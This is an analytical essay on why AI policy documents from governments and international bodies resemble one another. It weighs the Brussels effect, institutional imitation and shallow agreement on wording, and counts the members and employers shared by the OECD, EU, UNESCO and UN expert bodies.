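The legal scholar Anu Bradford would call this the "Brussels effect". As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises her argument, the EU exports its standards because its market is very large and its rules are strict, so companies often follow those rules even where no law obliges them to. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) applies the argument to a small country. Guatemalan companies that want to sell in the EU must meet its AI rules, whatever Guatemalan law requires. Once they have paid to comply, they will probably lobby their own government to impose the same standards on competitors that sell only at home. Lawyers call the companies' compliance the *de facto* effect and the change in national law the *de jure* effect. Both can happen without Guatemalan officials consulting experts or admiring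 European values.

The AI Act seems well suited to spreading rules through market power. It applies directly to companies as well as governments, without national legislation to implement it, and it covers providers outside the EU whose systems affect people inside it, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. Market power should therefore produce similar binding rules, especially on matters that cost companies money, such as testing and documentation. The similarity should appear after the EU has legislated and be strongest in countries that sell a lot to Europe. Shared experts, by contrast, could produce similar statements of principle even in countries that export nothing to Europe.

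The AI Act cannot explain why the earlier texts are alike, because they came out before the Commission proposed it. Faveri and Bhasin's collection includes 35 strategies published by the end of 2020, and the OECD Principles are nearly two years older than the proposal. The GDPR is old enough to have shaped the privacy content of these documents, but it could not have shaped much else in them.

The evidence on the Act's influence since then is mixed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits it with an effect like the GDPR's, but also reports criticism that EU rules may not suit the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. The study of privacy policies found only faint traces of the Act. It reports that few governments have imitated the EU's approach, and mentions a legal commentary that calls the phenomenon a "Brussels Mirage". Even where the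 effect occurs, it is little evidence of what people believe. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* objects to treating compliance as proof that European values deserve to prevail. A company that follows a rule to keep its customers may well think the rule is foolish.

The EU has authority over its own members as well as a market. Bucher and colleagues write that its coordinated plan of December 2018 required every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Some missed the deadline, but 2019 was still the year with the most documents in Faveri and Bhasin's collection. A shared deadline makes strategies appear together, which can look as if governments were getting the idea from one another.

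Faveri and Bhasin also compared member states' strategies with those of three regional bodies. EU members share the Commission's economic ambitions, emphasis on skills and interest in regulation, though most give less attention to diversity and inclusion. African strategies match the African Union's even more closely, with only two national goals missing from the continental text. The Nordic and Baltic countries' strategies have much less in common with their regional strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that the EU's legal authority explains the similarity among its members' strategies, and that African governments with little AI policy capacity used the African Union's strategy as a template.

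The African Union's text could plausibly have been a template for Kenya's 2025 strategy, but not for the one Mauritius published in 2018, because the African Union adopted its text only in July 2024. The European comparison has the same problem. The EU text seems to be the Commission's 2025 action plan, which is newer than most of the national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin compare it with. Member states may have followed the Commission's earlier 2018 plan, or the EU may have taken ideas from member states.

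### Copying under uncertainty

Governments may also copy because they don't know what else to do. *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, is the usual source for this idea. They noticed that organisations in the same field become more alike even as each tries to change itself, and called the process isomorphism. It can be coercive, when a law or a powerful partner imposes a practice; mimetic, when an organisation that is unsure what to do imitates one that seems successful; or normative, when a profession spreads its ideas of good practice through networks and job changes. Mimetic isomorphism is roughly what researchers who study policy diffusion call emulation.

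If imitation makes the texts alike, many organisations should copy the well-known, prestigious ones, including organisations that never shared staff or advisers with the drafters. The copies should appear in a burst after an unsettling event, before anyone knows whether the original worked.

News organisations are a good test of this view because ChatGPT unsettled all of them at once. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, contacted 207 media organisations and obtained 52 sets of AI guidelines from 12 countries. Most of the others did not reply, and ten had guidelines but would not share them. Of the 33 sets with a known date, 29 appeared in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

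Forty-seven of the 52 guidelines tell journalists to disclose the use of AI, 44 require human supervision, and only four mention any way to enforce the rules. Becker and colleagues describe almost two-thirds of the features they coded as homogeneous, meaning that more than 60 per cent of the guidelines agreed. That threshold is low, since at least half must always agree on a yes-or-no question, but the figures for disclosure and supervision are far above it.

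They also compared phrasing by translating all the documents into English and counting the five-word sequences that each pair of AI guidelines shared. They did the same for ten general editorial guidelines, the older rule books that cover all of a news organisation's journalism. The AI guidelines shared less wording than the editorial ones. The guidelines from the BBC and the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which were early and widely noticed, were at the centre of the main cluster, as imitation would predict. But the guidelines also grouped by original language, and the two most similar sets came from the British broadcaster ITN and Canada's CBC.

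Becker and colleagues conclude that isomorphism is the likely explanation, though they state that they cannot establish causes. They considered whether every newsroom had simply started from the same concerns, but rejected this, arguing from Occam's razor that it is simpler to suppose the newsrooms modelled their policies on one another. That explanation is not obviously simpler. Every newsroom had to deal with the same chatbot in the same months, and a common problem should lead them to agree on themes while sharing relatively little phrasing.

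Their comparison with social media is a better argument. Newsrooms across the world had to respond to social media too, but earlier studies found far less agreement among their social media guidelines. Apparently a common problem does not always lead to common rules. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because those studies were small and used different methods.

Other research on organisations gives some support to imitation as an explanation, but not as the only one. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, also finds that newsrooms with AI policies prioritise transparency, human supervision and verification. But Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), who looked at news organisations and universities in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, stress how much policies vary even within one sector. In finance, *Approaching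 Emergent Risks* (2024) reports that firms have come to manage AI risk in similar ways, only partly because of pressure from regulators.

### Imitation with the help of experts

Isomorphism partly overlaps with the expert-network view. Its normative form works through professional networks and people who change jobs, so the theory already covers shared experts. Becker and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the news guidelines are alike. The core community working on AI in journalism is fairly small, and its members exchange ideas through programmes such as JournalismAI at the London School of Economics.

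Emulation and shared experts can also contribute to the same document in different ways. A ministry that is nervous about AI might decide to follow the OECD because its neighbours have, then hire someone who sat in the OECD's expert group to adapt the text and supply the wording. Without either the neighbours' example or the expert, the document would probably have been less similar to the OECD's.

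A common problem explains less of the similarity. It can lead two texts to cover transparency, but it is unlikely to give them the same definition of an AI system or the same seven requirements in the same order. Even shared topics may have another source. Bucher and colleagues note that the OECD published a report in 2019 outlining the focus areas of AI strategies, and that many governments wrote theirs afterwards. Radu found that most strategies defer to existing international standards. Some of the 71 strategies that support research may do so because governments were following a checklist.

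Imitation and shared drafters are hard to tell apart because both produce matching phrases. If a phrase is more common in documents that share drafters, even among countries with the same language and region, the drafters probably carried it from one document to another. A matching phrase that had previously appeared only in an unpublished draft would be stronger evidence, since people who had not seen the draft could not have copied it.

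## The view that the texts agree only in their wording

Shared experts, common problems, market pressure and imitation all explain a similarity that may be limited to wording. Two governments can promise transparent and fair AI in the same words and then pass very different laws. In that case, whoever supplied the words had only a small effect on policy. Faveri and Bhasin, who found near-universal support for research and ethics in national strategies, call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence".

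Researchers studying government reform faced the same problem a generation ago. In the 1980s and 1990s, many countries announced that they would run public services more like businesses, and some academics declared that the developed world was converging on one model. Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, replied that people were using "convergence" for four different things. Governments may start to talk about the same ideas, publicly decide to adopt the same reforms, work in more similar ways, or get more similar results. Any of these can happen without the next. For example, Britain adopted a national citizen's charter, a public promise about standards of service, in 1991, followed by France in 1992 and Belgium and Italy in 1993. The Italian charter had so little effect that the government relaunched it in 1995, and in 1998 most Italians still could not remember hearing of it.

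Pollitt also pointed out that researchers can study talk and decisions from a desk but must visit offices to study practice. Most research on AI governance texts is desk research, so it provides a lot of evidence about shared language but rather little about what officials do with it.

### What the ethics guidelines agreed on

The best-known count of shared language comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich. They collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and the rest came mainly from universities, professional associations, campaign groups and international organisations. The researchers sorted the ethical language into 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each.

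| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
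| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but the five most common each appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues described this as an emerging global convergence.

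The right-hand column is a reason to be careful with these numbers. A document that called for respect for diversity and one that called for a right to sue would both count towards the 68 for justice and fairness. Privacy and trust are much narrower categories, so they were bound to score lower. Reviewers who define the categories differently, or collect other documents, get different lists of principles. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several such reviews and finds that justice and fairness is the only principle they all treat as core.

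Jobin and colleagues then read the passages behind the counts and found that the documents mostly agreed only on the names of the principles. The drafters differed over what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to achieve it. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some drafters disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable. On beneficence, companies tended to write about benefits to customers, while other drafters wrote about benefits to everyone, the planet or "all sentient creatures". Most documents that mentioned trust called for more of it, but one warned against trusting AI too much.

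Some of the disagreement followed the drafters' interests. Companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias considerably more than about discrimination. Engineers can reduce bias by adjusting a system, whereas discrimination is a legal wrong. Data protection offices and non-profit groups usually proposed audits to make AI transparent, while most proposals for technical fixes came from the private sector.

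Governments that endorse the same principles could also disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. Jobin and colleagues noted, for example, that correcting bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while protecting privacy means giving people more control over their data.

This is good evidence that the words are open to different interpretations, but weaker evidence that governments disagree, because governments and intergovernmental organisations issued only 26 of the 84 documents. A trade union, a software company and a privacy regulator would probably interpret fairness differently even within one country. The collection also stops in April 2019, a month before ministers adopted the OECD Principles, so it cannot show whether those principles later brought the interpretations closer together.

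Two of the three researchers repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe committee that did the early work on its AI treaty. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reviewed 116 documents and found the same five leading principles, along with sharp disagreement over what people should do in practice. They reused the 2019 categories, so the second list does not independently confirm the first. In a new comparison of regions, they found that privacy and fairness varied least between Council of Europe members and the rest of the world. Documents from member countries emphasized solidarity and trust more, and beneficence and dignity less.

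### How much weight governments give each theme

Governments that accept the same list and mean roughly the same by it may still care about different parts of it. Several research groups have tried to measure this by calculating how much of each document deals with each subject.

*2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) applied topic modelling to 213 documents from 54 countries, counting the EU as a country. (Its methods section gives the total as 221.) This is the Stimson Center analysis that placed Spain in a Latin American cluster. The program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without using the words' meanings. It treats each group as a topic and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The researchers then read the word lists and decide what the topics are about.

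For the main national plans, this produced seven clusters. The United States, China and Japan shared a vocabulary of datasets, hardware, engineering and cybersecurity. Germany and Switzerland wrote more about dialogue and coordination within Europe, while Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius wrote a lot about farming. Singh and colleagues compare the available ideas to a wardrobe from which each government picks an outfit. Some items are new, such as India's policies for start-ups, while others are "hand-me-downs", such as the passages on inclusion and diversity that many EU members took from the EU's own plan.

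The clusters are less reliable than they look. The words that define the EU cluster include "programme" and "centre", and "centre" also helps define the cluster around Britain. These spellings may reflect British usage as much as policy. "Axis" helps define the Latin American cluster, but the researchers explain that it is a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, which they render as "objectives". Part of the similarity between Spain's plan and Peru's may therefore come from translation software.

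Singh and colleagues also found some evidence against the view that agreement is only superficial. They added 167 more specialised documents, from ministries, agencies and commissions, and expected sharper topics. Instead, most countries clustered around three topics covering the basics of AI policy, and national differences were smaller than among the headline plans. If governments agreed only on slogans, their detailed documents should differ more than their headline plans. But a topic model groups documents by vocabulary, so it cannot show whether two ministries that both write about regulators, bias and harm want the same rule.

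A newer analysis avoids some of these problems by scoring what a text is about, regardless of its wording. In the article that Spill republished, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, who founded the policy database x.Machina, scored the latest flagship strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They found four groups. One, which includes France, Germany, Canada and Saudi Arabia, leans towards ethics and regulation. Another, which includes the United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh, stresses growth, along with climate and data. A third, which includes China, India, Japan and Estonia, gives more weight to the economy and public services. The last group, which is small and includes Finland and Malawi, also leans towards ethics and regulation, but its strategies touch only lightly on any of the eight themes.

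Palladino found that the Italian and Finnish strategies cited the EU expert group's guidelines, but Antoine and Chalmers place Italy in the group that stresses growth and Finland in the group whose strategies say little about any theme, including ethics. Citing a document evidently does not commit a government to its priorities, though Antoine and Chalmers used the latest strategies, which may not be the versions Palladino read. They also warn that a country's place on their map depends on which document represents it. They used the American action plan of 2025, and say that the White House's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere.

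### What happens when principles become rules

Strategies are mostly promises, so comparing laws and draft laws is a better test of whether agreement is shallow. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) describes a 2024 comparison by the Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation. The project's staff went through 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, paragraph by paragraph. They labelled every provision with one of more than 70 requirements and assigned each requirement to one of the five OECD principles.

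Accountability made up a large share of the requirements everywhere, including over 40 per cent in the EU's AI Act and over 30 per cent in the American rules. China devoted over 30 per cent of its requirements to fairness, more than any other jurisdiction. Safety accounted for about a fifth in every jurisdiction. Transparency had its largest share, over 25 per cent, outside the EU, the United States and China. Inclusive growth had the smallest share, with a high of just over 10 per cent in the United States.

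This OECD principle covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, as well as fairness and privacy, so a data security rule can count towards it as readily as a ban on discrimination. The large Chinese share therefore shows that Chinese regulators wrote many provisions that fit under this heading, but not that they share the OECD's idea of fairness, let alone of democratic values.

The differences are larger at the level of individual requirements. In a follow-up, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (2024), Fritz and Giardini counted 74 requirements. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation appeared in all seven jurisdictions, and more than a third of the requirements appeared in only one or two. Governments that regulated the same issue also did so in different ways. Some addressed discrimination by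 giving people a right to contest an AI system's output, while others banned discriminatory systems. Some protected privacy by creating rights for the people whose data companies hold, while others concentrated on keeping the data secure.

These numbers have two limitations. Some of the rulebooks were still drafts, and a draft may lose its most unusual provisions before it becomes law. The shares also measure only how many provisions deal with a subject, and one strict prohibition can matter more than ten paragraphs on record-keeping. A later survey still supports the general finding. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) covered AI laws in the EU, Britain, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States and also concluded that approaches differ significantly.

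### Transparency in three laws

Transparency, the most common principle in the 2019 count, is a shared word that can cover many different requirements. Under the OECD's version, those who build or run AI systems should give people meaningful information suited to the context, so that those people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge outcomes that harm them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, governments implement this through watermarks on AI output, information that companies must disclose without being asked, and rights for users to request information.

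The EU's AI Act uses all of these, mainly to benefit the organisation that buys a system and the people it affects. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must supply instructions clear enough for the buyer to interpret the results. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must mark AI-generated images and audio. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the part that AI played.

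China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to make their services more transparent. They must label generated images and video for users. Providers must give regulators a fuller explanation during inspections, covering the source, size and type of their training data, the rules used to label it, and how their algorithms work.

California put the word "transparency" in the title of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which covers only developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and must publish a report when they release a new model. A company could meet these duties without labelling any images or explaining a decision to a rejected job applicant.

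There is some real agreement, since the EU and China both require labels on artificial images. A shared worry about fakes would explain this without any shared experts. But Fritz and Giardini note that the kinds of content companies must watermark differ between jurisdictions.

### How much power this leaves the drafters

If the texts agree mostly in their wording, membership lists and matching phrases will exaggerate what shared drafters achieved. For example, an expert might help write an international declaration and then advise two ministries that both put "transparency" in their strategies. Lawyers and legislators in each country would still decide who must disclose what, and to whom, so the expert's obvious influence on the strategies might not be detectable in the laws.

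The vagueness may also explain why the phrases spread easily. Fritz and Giardini argue that governments can align internationally only at a high level of abstraction. A phrase that commits nobody to anything specific is easy to accept, which may be why experts succeed in carrying such phrases from committee to committee. Ienca told Science|Business, in *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), that disagreement over details made a general AI treaty unlikely. The Council of Europe opened one for signature five years later, but only by letting each party choose how to apply it to private companies.

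Singh, Dua and Shehu, the George Mason University team behind the wardrobe comparison, reach a related conclusion about states in a later paper, *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*. They argue that governments choose from a common set of options for their own domestic and regional reasons, and that the leading powers lead less clearly than scholars once thought. Their evidence is about countries, not individual experts, but if a great power cannot control these choices, an adviser probably cannot either.

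Legal definitions of AI are an important exception. A definition decides which systems a law covers, and a legislature can copy one into its own statute. A mistake in a definition would have the same effect in every country that copied it, whereas each country's own lawyers would have to work through a badly worded principle before it took effect.

People who think shared drafters matter can reasonably reply that a common vocabulary determines which questions officials ask, even if it does not determine the answers. Pollitt allows for this when he describes convergence in talk as a converging "conceptual agenda". Jobin similarly told Science|Business that those who issue the principles might shape the whole discussion, and that regulations or treaties might take no account of countries that were absent from the start.

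Ienca and Vayena's report for the Council of Europe shows how this could happen. They counted which principles appeared most often in earlier guidelines and told the committee that the top five marked priority areas for oversight and possible binding rules. The eventual treaty has articles on nearly the same list: transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It also has one on human dignity, which Ienca and Vayena had found in few guidelines and wanted governments to examine further. The treaty's drafters may have taken that from the report, or from the Council of Europe's long history of human rights law.

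Governments might have asked most of these questions without the shared experts. Two of the three requirements that Fritz and Giardini found everywhere, data protection and non-discrimination, have a long legal history unrelated to AI. The case for the experts' influence is stronger on questions that older law seldom raised, such as whether a company must be able to explain how its software reached a result. The EU expert group made explicability one of its four principles, and the AI Act later gave some people a right to an explanation. Data protection law had already moved in that direction, so the group does not deserve all the credit, but on a question like this a few drafters could have changed what legislators thought they had to address.

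## How far the drafting bodies share people

If a few drafters can change which questions legislators ask, it matters whether the same few people drafted the documents everywhere. The expert-community view predicts that some people will have served on several of the bodies. There seems to be no published count of the members that the main bodies share, but one could be compiled from the membership lists that most of them publish.

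### Names on more than one list

Five bodies make a reasonable test of this overlap: the OECD's expert group of 2018–19 (55 members), the EU's High-Level Expert Group (52 at its first meeting), UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group (24), the UN advisory body that reported in 2024 (39), and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (40), whose members started in February 2026. The scientific panel assesses research and does not write principles or rules, but governments will probably quote it when they write their own.

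The OECD published a full list of its group's members. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list the 44 members who attended in June and the eight who sent apologies. The UN lists the members of its two bodies in *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* and *Panel Members*.

The UNESCO count uses five members whose appointment appears in a biography or an announcement. The World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* identifies her as the group's chair and a professor at the University of Pretoria. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022) names its director, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a member. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* covers a former Indian ambassador, and the IEEE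 Robotics and Automation Society's *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group* covers a roboticist. The fifth is Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist and member of parliament, whose UN biography mentions the group. UNESCO's figures are therefore minimums, and finding no match with another body is only weak evidence that they shared no members.

Roster overlap is the number of people two lists have in common. Dividing it by the length of the shorter list makes sense because the overlap can't be larger than that. The last column below counts companies that had different employees on the two bodies, and treats DeepMind as part of Google.

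| Bodies compared | People on both lists | Share of the shorter list | Companies with staff on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD group and EU group | 2 | 4% of 52 | Google, IBM, Element AI |
| OECD group and UN advisory body | 0 | 0% of 39 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| OECD group and UN panel | 0 | 0% of 40 | Google, Microsoft |
| EU group and UN advisory body | 2 | 5% of 39 | Google |
| EU group and UN panel | 1 | 2.5% of 40 | Google |
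| UN advisory body and UN panel | 0 | 0% of 39 | Google, Microsoft |
| UNESCO group and UN advisory body | at least 4 | at least 17% of 24 | not counted |
| UNESCO group and OECD group | none found | unknown | not counted |
| UNESCO group and EU group | none found | unknown | not counted |
| UNESCO group and UN panel | none found | unknown | not counted |

The five lists have 210 places between them. Nine people hold two places each, and nobody seems to hold three. Without UNESCO, the other four lists contain 181 different names, and only five of those people appear on more than one list. The similarity between these bodies' texts is not due to the same people sitting on all of the bodies.

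The only two members of both the OECD and EU groups were Nozha Boujemaa, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, went from the EU group to the UN advisory body. Mark Coeckelbergh is the only member of the EU group on the UN panel. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* places him at the University of Vienna in 2018, and the UN lists him there now, so both refer to the same person. Ruttkamp-Bloem, Zeng, Gill and Al-Abdulkarim served on both UNESCO's drafting group and the UN advisory body.

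It is hard to judge whether two shared names is a lot, but random selection gives a rough comparison. *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports that the UN received about 2,000 nominations. If the EU group and the UN advisory body had both been picked at random from the same 2,000 people, they would share about one member on average (52 × 39 ÷ 2,000). They actually share two. On the same assumption, the OECD and EU groups would share 1.4 members on average, and they also share two. UNESCO's group and the UN advisory body would share 0.5 on average, and they share at least four.

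The number of shared members expected by chance depends on a guess about how many people were plausible candidates. With a pool of 500, about the number who applied to join the EU group, the OECD and EU groups would share nearly six members by chance. But their overlap doesn't look unusually large with any plausible pool, and the overlap between UNESCO's group and the UN advisory body looks unusually large with almost any pool.

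The four people who connect UNESCO with the UN advisory body come from South Africa, China, India and Saudi Arabia. UN bodies have to include every region, so officials who needed a member from Africa or the Gulf may have gone back to people they had already worked with. Gill is a special case because he was the Secretary-General's envoy on technology by 2023.

Shared members may also disagree with each other. Dignum was one of the two academics who reportedly threatened to leave the EU group if its guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, while Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Anyone tracing a common view from the EU group to the UN advisory body would have to decide which of them brought it.

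The count includes only the EU group's original members, so it may miss a later replacement who also sat on another body.

### People whom the lists leave out

Boujemaa probably had the best opportunity of the nine to carry wording between documents. She co-led the OECD subgroup on the lifecycle of an AI system while the EU group was writing its guidelines, and the two texts came out a month apart. Both call for "trustworthy AI". But two officials had much the same opportunity. Karine Perset of the OECD attended the EU group's first meeting as an observer. Irina Orssich of the European Commission also attended that meeting, and she sat in the OECD's group. Counting them would raise the number of links between the two bodies from two to four.

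The institutions were in closer contact than their outside experts were. The World Bank, a UN crime research institute and Japan's mission to the EU sent observers to the EU group's first meeting, and UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, had also been due to send them. UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication, Moez Chakchouk, was an invited member of the OECD's group.

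Staff also influenced what the EU group discussed. At the first meeting, the Commission split the members into four groups to choose priorities for the ethics guidelines, and gave them notes listing possible priorities, which they could rank and add to. The members also heard a presentation of an earlier statement on AI by the European Group on Ethics, a standing advisory committee. The Commission had already said in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) that the guidelines would build on that committee's work. The minutes don't name the speaker for most remarks, so it is impossible to tell how far the members moved away from the topics they were given. They did want a European plan for AI that was not "cut and paste from the rest of the world".

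The expert lists also omit government negotiators. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that around 300 people, representing 102 member states, attended the sessions that worked on the experts' draft. The United States, then not a member, sent observers. A diplomat who negotiated the OECD Principles and then attended the UNESCO sessions would be a shared drafter but appear on neither expert list.

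Members of the drafting bodies also meet in groups that draft nothing binding. In July 2023 the OECD convened an Expert Group on AI Futures to consider where the technology might lead. OECD (2023) lists 54 participants at the first meeting, including four OECD staff. Ten of the other 50, or one in five, had sat or would later sit on one of the four bodies with full membership lists. Four came from the OECD's earlier group, and Dignum, Andrea Renda and Francesca Rossi came from the EU group. Dignum and two others joined the UN advisory body that October, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, now co-chairs the UN panel. By comparison, the EU group, which is the best connected of the four bodies, has five of its 52 members on one of the other three.

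Two of the Futures group's three co-chairs, Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry, had sat on the earlier bodies. Effy Vayena, who co-wrote the 2019 count of ethics guidelines, also took part. Any network of shared experts is therefore easier to see in a group like this than in the committees whose texts people compare.

However, the participants' discussions do not suggest a shared set of beliefs. They disagreed about open-source models and about how much attention to give artificial general intelligence and existential risk. Some complained that governments already had many advisory groups giving them contrasting advice.

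### Employers that reappear

Companies reappear more often than people do. Google is the only company on all four full lists, with a different person each time: Verity Harding of DeepMind at the OECD, Jakob Uszkoreit in the EU group, James Manyika as co-chair of the UN advisory body, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind on the UN panel. Microsoft has been on three. OpenAI had Jack Clark in the OECD's group and Mira Murati on the UN advisory body. IBM and Element AI, a Canadian start-up, each had one person at the OECD and another in the EU group. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists the EU group's corporate members.

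The UN advisory body and the UN panel have no members in common, but the University of Tokyo, ETH Zurich, Stanford and the University of Pretoria have people on both. Among governments, the United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of this overlap. Cyrus Hodes, an adviser to its AI minister, sat in the OECD's group, and the minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, sat on the UN advisory body.

A shared employer matters more if it is a company or a ministry than if it is a university. A company's policy department can agree on a position and send different employees to argue for it on different drafting bodies, whereas two Stanford professors may never have met. We can't tell from the lists whether Google did this. Large firms would also appear repeatedly if each body simply wanted someone from a leading AI company, since there are few of them.

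### How the UN chose its panel

The UN advisory body itself proposed a scientific panel, as IISD (2026) notes, and yet none of the advisory body's 39 members is on it. After the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, the Secretary-General invited applications. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, by the UN's count, and on 4 February 2026 he recommended 40. (The digital office had grown out of the technology envoy's office, so some continuity survived in the staff.)

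The Assembly then had to approve the list. At the same meeting it filled two seats on another UN body without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel. Its representative called the panel and the accompanying global dialogue on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

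Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to a state-owned bank. The only Russian on the panel, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreement. If they do, it may be easier to see who influenced the panel's reports than who influenced most of the earlier texts.

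The American objection was about the UN's authority, but two Americans are on the panel. Nobody at the meeting seems to have complained that the same experts were advising everyone, and this evidence suggests they had little reason to. The UN's search for geographical balance partly explains the limited overlap. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Only ten places went to citizens of EU countries, which limited how many former members of the EU group could join.

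The panel could still make governments' texts more alike if their drafters all rely on its work. It has since published a report, and the Secretary-General urged leaders to use it, describing it as "drawn from every region, and available to every government."

### Whether experts nominate people they already know

Even a small overlap could come from a closed circle if members tend to choose one another. There is no good study of this for AI. The closest evidence comes from environmental science. *Membership Nominations in International Scientific Assessments* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2017) examines the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed review of the state of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005 and involved about 1,360 experts. The study gathered data from 361 lead authors on who had nominated whom and which of 21 international organisations each person belonged to.

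Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and also chaired the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), directly or indirectly brought in 164 other people through nominations. The director, whom Watson had nominated, brought in 100 in the same way, and nobody else brought in more than 25. A few people at the start had therefore decided most of the membership.

Leifeld and Fisher then fitted a statistical model to estimate what made one expert nominate another, allowing for factors such as field, nationality and seniority. They report that one more shared membership in an international organisation roughly quadruples the odds of a nomination (an increase of about 306 per cent). That figure leaves out a second term in the same model, which reduces the effect as memberships accumulate. With both terms, the effect is still large, but it shrinks from a multiple of about 3.4 for the first shared membership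 to 2.4 for the second, and by the fifth there is no further gain.

Other connections mattered more. The odds of an expert nominating someone were over five times as high if the two shared a nationality, and about 24 times as high if they shared an employer or university. Gender made no clear difference.

This is a good reason to take the shared employers on the AI lists seriously, but the odds of any one nomination were so low that even four times those odds is small. Each author nominated only a few people out of hundreds, and most pairs who had served together elsewhere did not nominate each other. A strong preference for familiar people could therefore exist alongside the small overlaps on the AI lists.

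The preference for acquaintances also requires a system in which members choose members, as they did in the Millennium Assessment. Governments nominated most members of the OECD's group, while the Commission and the UN invited applications or nominations from outside and then picked the members themselves. Officials who know the same people could produce a similar pattern, but Leifeld and Fisher did not study officials. They also did not test whether the nominations affected the content of the assessment, and they point out that choosing acquaintances may simply be a quick way to find competent people who will do the work.

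### Whose research international organisations cite

Experts can influence a text without joining any committee if its drafters read their work, and citations are one way to measure this. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) collected 230,737 scientific papers that international organisations such as the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. They matched the papers to their authors and sorted the papers into 23 fields based on citations between them.

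To identify an elite in each field, the researchers split the credit for each cited paper equally among its authors, so each of five co-authors gets a fifth. They then rank the authors by credit and count down from the top until the people counted account for 30 per cent of the cited papers. Those people are the field's "policy-influential scientists". The fewer people it takes to reach 30 per cent, the more concentrated the field.

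In climate modelling it took 0.62 per cent of the authors, or 258 people out of about 41,600, compared with 3.5 per cent in data science and AI. In a network of co-authorship among the 300 most influential people in each field, the climate modellers formed one tight cluster, the Covid researchers split into several smaller ones, and the AI researchers had no clear core.

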